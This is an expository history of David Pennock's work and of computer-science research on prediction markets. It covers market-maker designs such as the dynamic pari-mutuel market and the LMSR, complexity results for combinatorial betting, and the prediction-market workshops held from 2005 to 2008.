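# David Pennock and the growth of computer-science research on prediction markets

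## What prediction markets are, and how Pennock came to study them

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, such as an election or the release of a film. People set up these markets to make forecasts. Traders who think they know something bet on it, and the resulting price gives outsiders an estimate of how likely the event is. Economists ran the first modern examples in the late 1980s. Computer scientists joined them roughly a decade later, working in algorithmic economics (also called economics and computation), the field where the two disciplines meet. David Pennock, who was among the first of these computer scientists, published on markets and probability as a graduate student in 1996 and has since worked on the subject at NEC, Yahoo!, Microsoft and Rutgers University.

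### What a price of 60 cents means

The basic contract is a security that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at 60 cents. Someone who puts the chance of the event at 70% expects to collect 70 cents and so expects to gain by buying, while someone who puts it at 50% expects to gain by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and if the two balance at 60 cents, an observer can read the price as a 60% chance.

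Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, a survey written for economists, point out that a security's price equals the probability of the event only if traders are risk neutral, meaning they care about their average winnings and not about how widely the results might vary. They find this assumption reasonable when the stakes are small. It fails when the event changes how badly traders need money. For example, a security that pays a dollar in a depression is a kind of insurance, so people might pay 60 cents for it even if they think the chance of a depression is much lower than 60 percent. Fees and a long wait for the payout also distort the price.

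Traders also disagree, and those with more money have more influence on the price. If every trader values a given percentage gain in wealth equally, however rich they are (economists call this logarithmic utility), and nobody tries to manipulate the price, it settles at the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. For example, if a trader with $300 thinks the probability is 50% and a trader with $100 thinks it is 90%, the price settles at 60 cents.

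A prediction market can be run by an auctioneer or a market maker. An auctioneer only matches traders with each other, and so risks no money. If the best offer to buy is 55 cents and the best offer to sell is 65, no trade takes place. A market with few traders looks inactive, which discourages others from joining. A market maker avoids this problem by trading with anyone at a quoted price, but it can lose money. If it sells 1,000 securities at 60 cents each, it collects $600 and owes $1,000 if the event happens. A program can act as the market maker, and much of the later research concerned how such a program should set prices without exposing its sponsor to ruinous losses. The best-known method is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised.

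### The subject before 2003

In 1988 the University of Iowa opened a market on that year's presidential election. Its contracts paid 2.5 cents for each percentage point of the popular vote that George H. W. Bush, Michael Dukakis or another candidate won, so each contract's price was a forecast of that candidate's vote share. The project grew into the Iowa Electronic Markets. Anyone with $5 could join, according to Scientific American (2008). Traders could hold positions of no more than $500. The US futures regulator exempted the project because the university ran it mainly for research and the sums were small.

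The Iowa record greatly helped the subject's reputation. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate that over four presidential elections, the market's forecasts in the final week missed the parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup poll. In a broader count, drawn from studies by the economist Robert Forsythe and others, Iowa prices beat political polls 451 times out of 596. Four elections is a small sample, though, and a poll measures how people would vote today, which is not quite a forecast. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves doubt that beating a mechanical reading of the polls is a very demanding test.

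Economists had other evidence. Charles Plott, Shyam Sunder and others had run laboratory experiments to study whether prices pool information scattered among traders. An internal market at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales better than the company's usual process, and one at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the planning tools still indicated that the project could meet it. Both firms had to subsidize their employees to get them to trade.

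Hanson wanted to go further and create markets wherever society needed an honest estimate. *Timeline of prediction markets* credits him with the first known corporate prediction market, at the hypertext venture Project Xanadu in 1990. He later argued for a market in scientific claims, whose prices would show what informed people believed about open research questions. By 1996, a prototype called Idea Futures was running on the web.

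His ideas also influenced the Policy Analysis Market, which the San Diego firm Net Exchange was developing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding it in 2001. Traders would have bet on the economies, civil stability and military affairs of Middle Eastern countries, such as how fast Egypt's non-oil output would grow in the next year. They could also have bet on combinations of events, such as an economic one and a political one, so that prices would show how traders thought the two were connected. But sample screens on the project's website included, faintly in the background, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it within a day.

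The betting exchange TradeSports soon listed a security paying $100 if John Poindexter, whose DARPA office ran the program, left by the end of August. Early trades implied a 40% chance. On July 31 the price jumped to around $80 within minutes of the first reports that he would resign. It slid back toward $50 during August as no date was announced, then closed at $96 on the day his resignation letter came.

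A month before the scandal, the market's designers had presented it at EC, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on electronic commerce (renamed Economics and Computation in 2014). EC was the natural place for a computer scientist interested in markets to publish. Computer scientists give refereed conference papers much of the standing that economists reserve for journal articles, and EC's audience cared about traders' incentives and also about how long a computer needs to work out the result, which was of little interest to most economics journals.

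### From combining beliefs to web games

Pennock came to markets from artificial intelligence. He studied physics and then computer science at Duke, and earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan. *Toward a Market Model for Bayesian Inference* (Pennock and Wellman, 1996) addresses an old question in artificial intelligence, which is how to combine the incompatible beliefs of several agents into one group belief. Racetrack odds already combine bettors' beliefs in a similar way, so Pennock and Wellman built a simulated economy, MarketBayes, out of a Bayesian network, a graph that stores the probabilities of many related events by recording how each depends on a few others.

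The goods in this economy are securities of the form "$1 if *a*". Simulated consumers represent the network's conditional probabilities. If the network gives a 50% chance that rain stops a game, a consumer trades until "$1 if rain and no game" costs half as much as "$1 if rain". Simulated producers make the prices of the parts add up to the price of the whole. If the securities for "rain and no game" and "rain and a game" cost 20 cents each while "rain" costs 45, a producer buys the first two, combines them into "rain", sells it at a profit, and repeats this until the gap closes. Pennock and Wellman proved that the economy has an equilibrium in which every price equals the network's probability, and that this equilibrium is unique for a broad class of networks. They had no general proof that step-by-step bidding would reach it.

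Two details of the paper matter for what came later. First, a market that covers every combination of *n* yes-or-no events needs on the order of 2ⁿ securities, over a thousand for ten events, and Pennock and Wellman hoped that the structure of a network would let designers manage with fewer. Second, they wrote that nobody, to their knowledge, had proposed a comprehensive market architecture for combining beliefs, but in a footnote they credited Hanson with an informed argument for the idea and a preliminary investigation of it.

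A follow-up, *Representing Aggregate Belief Through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (1997), replaced the specially built consumers with agents who have their own beliefs and bet on them as far as their aversion to risk allows. The consensus is the set of prices that balances their trades. Like the earlier papers, Pennock's 1999 thesis, *Aggregating probabilistic beliefs*, used the market as a device for computing, and it pursued the same theme through market mechanisms and graphical representations.

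That changed when Pennock took his first job, at NEC's research institute in Princeton. Real-money markets in the United States were subject to regulation, but many web games let people trade for fun. Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001), in *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games*, used data from three of them. Players on the Hollywood Stock Exchange use play money to trade on films and award nominees. Those on the Foresight Exchange bet play money on questions about science and society, and those in Formula One Pick Six predict race results. *Science* had published a short account of the first two that February.

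The main test, of calibration, grouped securities by price and counted how many paid off. Roughly one in five Foresight Exchange securities priced around 0.2 paid off, according to NEC Research Institute's *The power of play* (2001). Award nominees priced at about 10 Hollywood dollars won roughly twice as often as those at 5. For films, Pennock told Discover, in *Shares of Julia Roberts Closing Up Nine Points*, that the correlation between prices and takings was 94 percent. The highest-priced nominees also won six of the eight main Oscar categories in 2001.

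These results are good, but a high correlation shows only that the market judged films' relative takings well. Forecasts that were always double the actual takings would also correlate perfectly. Calibration, meanwhile, can only be measured on questions that have already closed. In February 2001 the Foresight Exchange gave a 77% chance that the Higgs boson would be discovered by 2005, and a 50% chance that there would be a moon base by 2025. Physicists found the Higgs in 2012, and there is no moon base. Two misses cannot refute a claim about averages, but the study had the least chance to check slow questions like these.

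Many economists would have objected to the play money because, in their view, people who risk nothing have little reason to think hard. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), which Pennock co-wrote, tested this by comparing forecasts of American football games from the real-money TradeSports and the play-money NewsFutures, and found no statistically significant difference. Pennock later helped to temper some of the enthusiasm for prediction markets. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), by Goel, Reeves and colleagues including Pennock, compared markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sporting and film events, and found that the markets' advantage was small.

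### The dynamic pari-mutuel market

Pennock moved from NEC to Overture, a search-advertising company in Pasadena. Yahoo! bought Overture in 2003, which brought him into Yahoo!'s research labs. He later spent six years as assistant managing director of Microsoft Research in New York, and in January 2020 he became director of DIMACS, the center for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science at Rutgers.

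At Yahoo! he designed a new market. *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation* (Pennock, 2004) starts from the pari-mutuel system that racetracks use. If bettors put $800 on horse A and $200 on horse B, and A wins, A's backers share the whole $1,000, so each dollar returns $1.25 (less the track's cut). Anyone can bet at any time, and the track risks no money. But a dollar bet early earns the same as a dollar bet late, so bettors have reason to wait for more information, and the amounts bet are a poor guide to bettors' opinions until just before betting closes.

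Pennock's remedy was to sell shares in each outcome at a price that rises as people buy. Early backers get more shares for their money and therefore a larger slice of the pot. The 2004 paper derives several possible price formulas. The one that ended up in use appears in Chen, Pennock and Kasturi, in *An Empirical Study of Dynamic Pari-mutuel Markets*. If traders hold *q*₁ shares in the first outcome, *q*₂ in the second and so on, the money in the market is

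C(*q*) = κ √(*q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₙ²)

where κ is a constant that sets the scale. A buyer pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it.

If κ = $1 and traders hold 30 shares of A and 40 of B, the pot holds √(900 + 1,600) = $50. A very small purchase of A then costs 30/50, or 60 cents, per share. If the market closed now and A won, each A share would pay 50/30, or about $1.67, so a buyer at 60 cents breaks even if A's probability is 36%, not 60%. A trader who thinks A is more likely than that buys 12 shares. The pot rises to √(42² + 40²) = $58, so the shares cost $8, and the implied probability of A rises to about 52%. If trading stopped there and A won, the 12 shares would return about $16.57.

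Pennock claimed that his design was the only known mechanism to combine guaranteed liquidity for buyers, no risk for the operator (beyond a fixed sum to start the pot) and prices that keep up with news. Hanson's scoring rule falls short only on risk, however, and Pennock conceded that this difference was "more technical than practical" because the rule's maximum loss is bounded. Pennock's design is also harder for traders, who don't know what a share will pay when they buy it because the payoff depends on later purchases. Inferring probabilities from the prices requires assuming that the current payoff is a fair guess at the final one, which he could not prove.

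The market went live in March 2005 as the Tech Buzz Game, which Yahoo! ran with the publisher O'Reilly Media. Players started with $10,000 in fantasy money and bought stocks in rival technologies, with payoffs that depended on each technology's share of Yahoo! searches. If half the searches in the game-console market were for Nintendo, Nintendo's "buzz score" was 50 and its shareholders divided half the money. The game launched with a price formula from the 2004 paper, which kept the ratio of two stocks' prices equal to the ratio of the money invested in them. In the second week, players discovered that this formula allowed riskless profits, and their trades drove prices in some markets toward zero. Yahoo! paused the game and reopened it on April 1 with the square-root formula, which doesn't allow such profits.

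Chen and colleagues report that when the contest ended in July, the market's implied score was within ten points of the real one for 162 of the 305 stocks and at least 50 points off for 21. That accuracy is modest, given that some markets split 100 points among as many as twelve stocks. Their more interesting finding is that in the following months, a technology's score tended to rise where the market implied a higher score than the current one. Some of that rise would happen without any foresight from traders, since a technology often recovers after an unusually quiet week.

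Play money also led to its own form of cheating. Only the top three players won prizes, so some people opened a second account and used it to push up the price of a stock that the first account then sold. Chen and colleagues flagged 175 traders for this pattern. The flagged traders made an average profit of $68,567 in play money, while everyone else lost an average of $661.

Even so, *A Strategic Model for Information Markets* (2007) treats Pennock's design and Hanson's scoring rules as the two designs that researchers had proposed specifically for drawing out information. One question Pennock left open in 2004 was whether his mechanism could handle bets on combinations of events. He had taken up such bets at EC the year before with Lance Fortnow, Joe Kilian and Wellman.

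## Betting on combinations of events: the problems that brought in Fortnow, Sami and Chen

A combinatorial prediction market accepts bets on combinations of events, so traders can bet on how events are connected without having a view on any one of them. For example, someone may think that the same party will win Ohio and Florida, but have no idea which party it will be. Fifty states with two possible winners each make 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes, or about a quadrillion, so no market can list a security for each one.

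At NEC, Pennock took up this problem with Lance Fortnow, a specialist in computational complexity. This branch of computer science classifies problems by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows with their size.

### Matching bets on logical formulas

In *Betting Boolean-Style* (2003), Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues proposed that traders write their own securities by combining events with "and", "or" and "not". Traders could also make conditional bets, such as a bet on A that the auctioneer refunds if B doesn't happen. The auctioneer collects everyone's orders and tries to solve the matching problem, which is to find a set of orders it can accept together without risk of loss.

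*Computational Aspects of Prediction Markets*, a 2007 set of slides by Pennock, Chen and colleagues, gives an example with three orders. One trader offers 40 cents for a security that pays $1 if A₁ happens. Another offers to sell "$1 if A₁ and A₂" for 10 cents, and a third offers to sell "$1 if A₁ and not A₂" for 20 cents. No two of these orders match, but the auctioneer can safely accept all three. It collects 40 cents and pays 30, so it gains 10 cents in every outcome. If A₁ happens, it owes the buyer $1, but exactly one of the two securities it bought also pays $1. If A₁ doesn't happen, none of the securities pays.

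Some matches exist only if the auctioneer can fill part of an order. Suppose one trader sells A₁ at 50 cents. A second offers 50 cents for "A₁ and A₂", on condition that at least one of the two events happens, and a third offers 40 cents for A₁, on condition that A₂ doesn't happen. If the auctioneer accepts all three orders in full, it loses 10 cents when neither event happens. If it fills 60% of the first two orders and all of the third, it never loses, and it gains 10 cents when neither event happens.

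Fortnow and his coauthors proved four results about how hard matching is. The difficulty depends on the number of events and on whether orders are divisible, meaning that traders will accept a partial fill. Events count as "few" if their number grows only as the logarithm of the length of the order list, which keeps the number of outcomes comparable to the length of the list.

| | Divisible orders | All-or-nothing orders |
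|---|---|---|
| Few events | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Many events | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

*Polynomial time* means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, a rate computer scientists generally regard as feasible. When there are few events and orders can be partly filled, the auctioneer can write one inequality for each outcome, requiring that it not lose money if that outcome occurs, and solve them together by linear programming, a standard optimization method.

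*NP* is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer is quick to check, given a solution. With few events and all-or-nothing orders, the auctioneer can easily check whether a proposed set of orders is safe, but the number of sets it might have to try grows exponentially. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe that any method of solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

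For problems in *co-NP*, a "no" answer is quick to check. With many events and divisible orders, a short list of outcomes is enough to prove that no match exists. To show that finding out whether a match exists is still hard, Fortnow and colleagues imagine a trader who offers 50 cents for "$1 if this formula is true". The auctioneer could lose 50 cents if some combination of events makes the formula true, and otherwise is certain to gain 50 cents. To decide whether this order is safe, the auctioneer must therefore decide whether the formula can ever be true, which is a famous NP-complete problem. To avoid assuming that someone would pay for a security that can never pay off, they use two orders instead. Each can pay off by itself, but both can pay off together only if the formula can be true.

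The last class, *Σ₂ᵖ*, covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" Here the question is whether the auctioneer can accept some set of orders without losing money in any outcome. For problems this hard, there is probably no quick way to check either a yes or a no answer. With an NP-complete problem, the paper explains, a solver has to be lucky, but with this one "you can't even tell if you've been lucky." Matching stays this hard even if every bet combines just three events. Rahul Sami, then at Yale, helped with a similar proof for bets with variable payoffs on at most two events.

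These are worst-case results, and a market's actual orders might be much easier to match. Fortnow and his coauthors point out that inference in Bayesian networks is even harder in theory, yet commercial software does it reasonably well. They also found an easy case, though they admit it is contrived. It resembles an insurance market in which customers want cover against any of several causes of loss and each insurer covers one cause. Four years later, in *Combinatorial Betting*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2007) had still not found a satisfactory set of allowable bets for markets with many events and divisible orders.

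### What a market can compute

Sami also coauthored a paper on a different question, whether trading brings out what the traders collectively know. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2004), first presented at EC in 2003, treats the market as a computer whose input is scattered among the traders. Each of *n* traders knows one bit, a 0 or a 1, and all start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of bits is. A security pays $1 if some function of the bits equals 1. In each round, every trader bids what they think the security is worth, and the market announces the average bid. The traders then work out what this average implies about the other bits and bid again.

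Suppose there are two traders, all four combinations of bits are equally likely, and the security pays $1 if at least one bit is 1. A trader who holds a 1 knows the security will pay and bids $1. If the other trader holds a 0, they bid 50 cents, and the price is 75 cents. The second trader can infer from that price that the first bid $1, so both bid $1 in the next round.

Now suppose the security pays if exactly one of the bits is 1, a function known as exclusive-or. Whichever bit a trader holds, the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each trader sees a 50% chance of a payout and bids 50 cents. Neither learns anything from the other's bid, and the price stays at 50 cents forever, even though the two traders could know the answer for certain by combining their information.

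The paper proves that the price is guaranteed to reach the correct value, whatever the traders' shared starting beliefs, exactly when the function is a weighted threshold function. This means that there are fixed weights *w* such that the security pays if and only if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ 1

where *x*₁ is the first trader's bit, and so on. A majority vote among three people qualifies, with a weight of ½ for each. Exclusive-or does not. Either bit alone would have to bring the sum to 1, so each weight would have to be at least 1. But then two 1s would bring the sum to at least 2, and the security would pay when it shouldn't.

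For any function outside this class, some set of starting beliefs leaves the price stuck at 50 cents, but those beliefs can be unusual. If each bit in the exclusive-or example has a 60% chance of being 1, independently of the other, a trader with a 1 bids 40 cents and a trader with a 0 bids 60. The average is then 50 cents only if the bits differ, so the first price reveals the answer. Feigenbaum and colleagues asked whether more typical beliefs would lead to very different results.

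When the market works, it needs at most *n* rounds. Each price gives the traders a linear equation in the unknown bits, and each equation that adds information removes at least one dimension from the set of possibilities. Some securities need at least *n*/2 rounds. For example, if a security pays when adding two binary numbers produces a final carry, traders may have to work back through the digits one round at a time.

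The model assumes that traders bid honestly, trade in every round and can do any calculation instantly, and that prices contain no noise. Whether rational traders would bid this way is "hard to say," according to the paper. The paper suggests that Hanson's scoring rule could help, since a trader who doesn't plan ahead does best under it by being honest, and the market could still compute the same class of functions.

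### Betting on the order of finish

By 2007 Yiling Chen was working with Pennock at Yahoo!, and the two began studying bets on races with Fortnow and the computer scientist Evdokia Nikolova. Ten horses can finish in 3,628,800 orders. Racetracks accept several kinds of bets but put each kind in a separate pool, so heavy betting on a horse to win need not improve its odds of finishing in the top two. In *Betting on Permutations*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2007) wanted a single auctioneer to handle all the bets together, and they compared two kinds of bets.

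A subset bet names either one horse and a set of positions ("A will finish first, third or tenth") or one position and a set of horses. If the auctioneer can accept part of a bet, it can find the most profitable set of bets in polynomial time, even though it must avoid a loss in every possible finishing order. An algorithm called the ellipsoid method can do this without listing all the finishing orders, as long as it has a quick way to find the worst one for any proposed set of bets. Because each horse takes one position and each position goes to one horse, finding the worst order means pairing horses with positions to maximize the total payout. Fast algorithms for such pairing problems have existed since the 1950s.

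A pair bet is a bet that one horse will beat another. Suppose three traders each offer 70 cents for a security that pays $1 if their bet wins. The first bets that A will beat B, the second that B will beat C, and the third that C will beat A. The auctioneer collects $2.10. The three bets form a cycle, so at most two of them can win, and the auctioneer keeps at least 10 cents. In general, the auctioneer can accept a cycle of *k* such bets without risking a loss if their prices total at least *k* − 1 dollars, and it can find the best cycle quickly.

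But looking at one cycle at a time isn't enough. The paper gives an example with six candidates and nine bets in which every cycle could lose the auctioneer at least 2 cents, yet accepting all nine bets guarantees a gain of 44 cents. Finding the most profitable set of pair bets is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), whether or not orders are divisible. The proof uses bets priced just under $1, so that the auctioneer's guaranteed profit depends on the smallest number of bets that must lose. Finding that number is the same as finding the fewest links to cut to remove every cycle from a network, a known NP-complete problem.

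With *n* horses there are only *n*(*n* − 1) possible pair bets, while the number of subset bets grows exponentially with *n*. Pair bets are nevertheless harder to match, so the number of available bets is a poor guide to how hard they are to match.

Ghodsi, Mahini and colleagues settled one of the questions the paper had left open. In *Permutation Betting Markets*, they showed that for all-or-nothing subset bets, even getting close to the highest risk-free revenue is computationally hard. *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations* (2008) changed the payoff. Traders choose any set of horse-and-position pairs and are paid in proportion to how many are right, and the organizer can compute prices for all the pairs in polynomial time.

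### Hanson's automated market maker

An auctioneer can do nothing if the orders don't fit together, and they rarely will when a small number of traders can choose among millions of bets. A market maker avoids this problem. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) builds one from a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected reward when they report honestly. The logarithmic rule pays *b* ln *r*, plus a constant, where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In Hanson's design, anyone can replace the current forecast with their own if they agree to pay what the rule owes the previous forecaster, so the sponsor pays only the last one.

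Traders can also experience this as an ordinary market, the LMSR. If they hold *q*₁ shares that pay $1 in the first outcome, *q*₂ in the second and so on, the cost function is

C(*q*) = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

and the price of outcome *i* is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

A buyer pays the increase in C, as in Pennock's dynamic pari-mutuel market. The sponsor chooses *b*. With a larger *b*, a given purchase moves the price less, but the sponsor can lose more.

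Suppose *b* = 100 and there are two outcomes, with no shares sold yet. C is 100 ln 2, or about $69.31, and each price is 0.50. A trader who buys 50 shares of the first outcome raises C to about $97.41, so the purchase costs about $28.09 and moves that outcome's price to about 0.6225. If that outcome happens, the shares pay $50 and the trader gains $21.91. The scoring rule gives the same gain, since 100 ln(0.6225/0.50) is about 21.91.

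A sponsor who starts with equal prices can lose at most *b* ln *n*, or $69.31 here, however much people trade. This cap also makes combinations cheap to subsidize. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combined outcomes, but the sponsor can lose at most 100 ln 1,024, or about $693, the same as with ten separate two-outcome markets. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives another reason to choose the logarithmic rule. It is the only scoring rule under which a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged.

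### Why the prices are hard to compute

The price formula has a term for every outcome, so a program can't simply add the terms up when there are 2⁵⁰ of them. In his 2007 slides, Pennock asked whether a market maker like Hanson's could always set prices in polynomial time for bets that an auctioneer can match in polynomial time. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), Chen, Fortnow, Nicolas Lambert, Pennock and Jennifer Wortman (now Jenn Wortman Vaughan) showed that the LMSR almost certainly can't always do this.

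Their proofs concern #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that require counting solutions rather than just deciding whether one exists, as in NP. A fast method for solving a #P-hard problem would also solve every problem in NP, co-NP and Σ₂ᵖ quickly. Each LMSR price is a sum over the outcomes where a bet wins divided by a sum over all outcomes, so computing prices is related to counting. With the right purchases, one could use the prices to count things that are known to be hard to count.

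Chen and her coauthors proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard for subset bets, even if traders can only bet that a given horse will finish in a given position. An auctioneer, however, can match divisible bets of this kind efficiently. LMSR pricing is also #P-hard for pair bets and for bets on "A or B" or "A and B". Prices can be computed efficiently for some special structures, such as the knockout tournaments that Chen, Pennock and Sharad Goel studied that year.

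For subset bets, the 2008 paper offers an approximation based on online learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weight it gives each of several experts. A standard method multiplies an expert's weight by an exponential factor after each result, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. LMSR prices follow the same formula, with shares bought in place of an expert's good results, and the known limit on the algorithm's regret also yields the loss cap *b* ln *n*.

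This connection let the researchers use a method that David Helmbold and Manfred Warmuth had developed for learning orderings. The market keeps a table with a row for each horse and a column for each position. A purchase of *q* shares multiplies the matching entry by e^(*q*/*b*), and the program then rescales rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. For a race with ten horses, the table holds 100 prices, instead of one for each of the 3.6 million possible finishing orders.

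The most the sponsor can lose rises to *bn* ln *n*. With ten horses and *b* = 100, that is about $2,303, compared with $1,510 for an exact LMSR over all finishing orders. This limit holds only as the program splits trades into ever smaller pieces. For pieces of any fixed size, the guarantee weakens as trading goes on. The prices also differ from those of the LMSR. In a race between two horses with *b* = 100, buying 50 shares of "A finishes first" moves the price from 0.50 to 0.56, whereas the LMSR would move it to 0.62. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, later developed the link with learning into a general design method.

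### Did Pennock start the field?

A biography from the RAD Collaboratory, Rutgers' program in artificial intelligence and data science, says that Pennock "initiated" the field of combinatorial prediction markets. This is wrong if it means that he originated the idea of such markets or was the first to build them. Hanson's 2003 paper describes a market on every combination of a set of variables, and *Betting Boolean-Style* treats it as existing work and thanks Hanson for useful discussions. Pennock's slides also credit Hanson with the market maker.

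Hanson's design had also been tested in the laboratory by then. *The Policy Analysis Market*, a two-page EC summary of the Pentagon's ill-fated market by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, describes tests at Caltech. The company Net Exchange compared a market in single events with two combinatorial designs, one that matched orders in batches and one that was the first implementation of Hanson's market maker. Both combinatorial designs did better, though the summary gives no figures, and the company chose Hanson's because of how it performed. His design could also work with any number of traders, which suited a market that might start with only a few. In an abstract published by DIMACS (2005), John Ledyard, Hanson and Takashi Ishikida describe experiments that used three variables with groups of three people, and eight variables, which make 256 possible states, with groups of six.

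In his 2003 paper, Hanson warned that storing every probability becomes infeasible at around thirty yes-or-no variables, which have over a billion combinations. He suggested restricting prices to those that a simple Bayesian network can represent, or running several market makers on overlapping sets of variables and letting traders profit by correcting any inconsistencies. He also warned that if a program only approximates its prices, traders who spot a pattern in the errors could drain the sponsor's money.

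Hanson did not prove which kinds of bets are easy to handle and which are hard. Pennock and his coauthors turned that question into a research program, with precise definitions, theorems and open questions for others to work on. Ghodsi and colleagues, for example, credit Chen, Fortnow, Nikolova and Pennock with introducing permutation betting markets. The biography's claim is therefore reasonable for the study of how much computation these bets require, but Pennock shares that credit with Fortnow, Kilian and Wellman, who wrote the first of these papers with him.

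## Workshops from 2005 to 2008, and the texts that taught the subject

In 2004, the people who studied prediction markets were scattered among economics, computer science, finance and a few companies. Three workshops between 2005 and 2008 brought many of them together. Pennock helped organize at least two of the workshops, and cowrote a textbook chapter and a survey that introduced newcomers to the computational side of the subject.

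### A first meeting at Rutgers

Pennock, Robin Hanson and the Caltech economist John Ledyard organized the first workshop, on "markets as predictive devices". It met from February 2 to 4, 2005, at DIMACS, the Rutgers center that Pennock now directs. Some of the speakers already knew each other. *Short Biographies of Workshop Speakers*, a page from an earlier meeting, apparently in 2002, lists Hanson, Ledyard and Pennock along with Joyce Berg and George Neumann of the University of Iowa.

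The first afternoon consisted of two 90-minute tutorials designed for people with little or no background knowledge. Berg covered the history of the markets, their trading rules and the law, and Hanson then covered theory, cheating, bets on combinations and possible uses. DIMACS limited the tutorials to the first 60 people to register.

Two days of talks followed, many of them on whether the markets could be trusted. Justin Wolfers addressed the economist Charles Manski's argument that little theory supported reading prices as probabilities. Wolfers described conditions under which a price equals the traders' average belief, and reported that in a broad class of models the two are usually close. Three talks in a session on manipulation were about what happens when someone trades to move the price. Hanson's was titled "Manipulators increase information market accuracy". Manipulation can have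 this effect because a trader who overpays to push up a price is offering a profit to anyone who knows better, which gives informed people more reason to trade.

Neumann described two markets on the severity of influenza in Iowa. The first, in 2004, ran for four months among medical staff at the university's hospitals, who traded for play money. The second ran for 25 weeks, paid cash and was open to health professionals across the United States. According to the abstract DIMACS published, a forecast even one or two weeks ahead could help local officials decide whom to vaccinate and how to staff hospitals.

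Computer science had a small place in the workshop, which was mostly a meeting of economists and people who ran markets. In the last session of the last day, Fortnow spoke on computational complexity, Wellman on traders' strategies and Pennock on the dynamic pari-mutuel market. These were three of the 27 scheduled talks. The workshop gave the computer scientists an audience that did not usually attend EC.

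The workshop ended with a panel of Hanson, Ledyard and Charles Polk on the failure of the Policy Analysis Market, a project all three had worked on. In an open session where anyone could speak for five minutes, Murray Turoff of the New Jersey Institute of Technology gave a talk called "I'm glad to see you've all discovered the Delphi method!" In the Delphi method, experts make forecasts anonymously, see what the others said, and revise. Turoff had a point, since no one can say a market is worth the trouble without comparing it with simpler ways of pooling opinions.

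### A public session for companies

On December 13, 2006, Yahoo! held a free public session at its Sunnyvale headquarters on how companies could use prediction markets. Inkling Markets credits Pennock with setting it up in *Inkling to speak at prediction market conference at Yahoo* (2006). James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* had popularized the idea, moderated. Speakers included Hanson and people from Google, HP, Microsoft, Yahoo! and two suppliers of market software.

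An attendee from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group in California, described the evening in the institute's *Prediction Markets at Yahoo! ConFab*. Leslie Fine of HP said that the company's pioneering trial had covered only about a dozen events in three years, with 10 to 15 active traders. Bo Cowgill reported that Google was moving from cash rewards to reputation, because employees mostly ignored the prizes but closely followed the list of top traders. Adam Siegel of Inkling blamed most failures on traders who didn't understand the concept, software that was too hard to use, and badly written questions.

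The attendee was excited by the potential but dismayed by how little the speakers agreed on. In theory, for example, people should not bet on outcomes they can influence, but many of the companies allowed it and their markets still seemed to work. This was useful for a manager to know, but the session offered little of the "how to" instruction that the announcement had advertised.

### San Diego, 2007

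The second workshop took place at EC 2007 in San Diego. Yiling Chen, Ledyard, Pennock and the economist Eric Zitzewitz organized it and described it as a follow-up to the "success of the first workshop held in 2005". The 2005 meeting at Rutgers had relied mainly on invited speakers, but anyone could submit a paper to the second. Computation was also more prominent. The call for papers for the *Second Workshop on Prediction Markets* (2007) starts its discussion of research problems with the design of markets for combinations of events, and mentions thin trading and matching orders as technical challenges. It went out on a mailing list for researchers who study uncertainty in artificial intelligence, the field Pennock came from.

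The organizers let contributors republish their workshop papers. Computer-science conferences generally refuse previously published work, so this rule allowed a student to present an unfinished result, hear objections and still submit the finished version to EC.

That week, Chen gave a tutorial called "Prediction markets: economics, computation, and mechanism design", and the main conference included *Betting on Permutations* and a paper by Nikolova and Sami on traders' strategies.

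### Chicago, 2008

The third workshop filled the afternoon of July 9, 2008, at EC in Chicago. Fortnow, the conference's general chair, called prediction markets "a fertile area of study" in a post on his blog, *Electronic Commerce and Prediction Markets* (2008), and pointed readers to the workshop. The published schedule names no organizers, so it isn't evidence that Pennock, Fortnow or anyone else in particular organized the workshop. The series seems to have ended with this workshop. The University of Copenhagen's *Research Workshop on Prediction Markets* (2008), held that December, was a separate event.

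The RAD Collaboratory biography says that Pennock cofounded three workshops but doesn't name them. They may not be these three, since meetings in the same series would normally count as one workshop.

Most of the Chicago talks were about uses and evidence. Todd Henderson discussed markets for corporate governance and for predicting crime. Andreas Graefe compared prediction markets with face-to-face meetings and with Turoff's Delphi method. Hajime Mizuyama presented a system for forecasting demand within a firm. The talks included little on computational complexity, perhaps because the main conference now had its own session on prediction markets.

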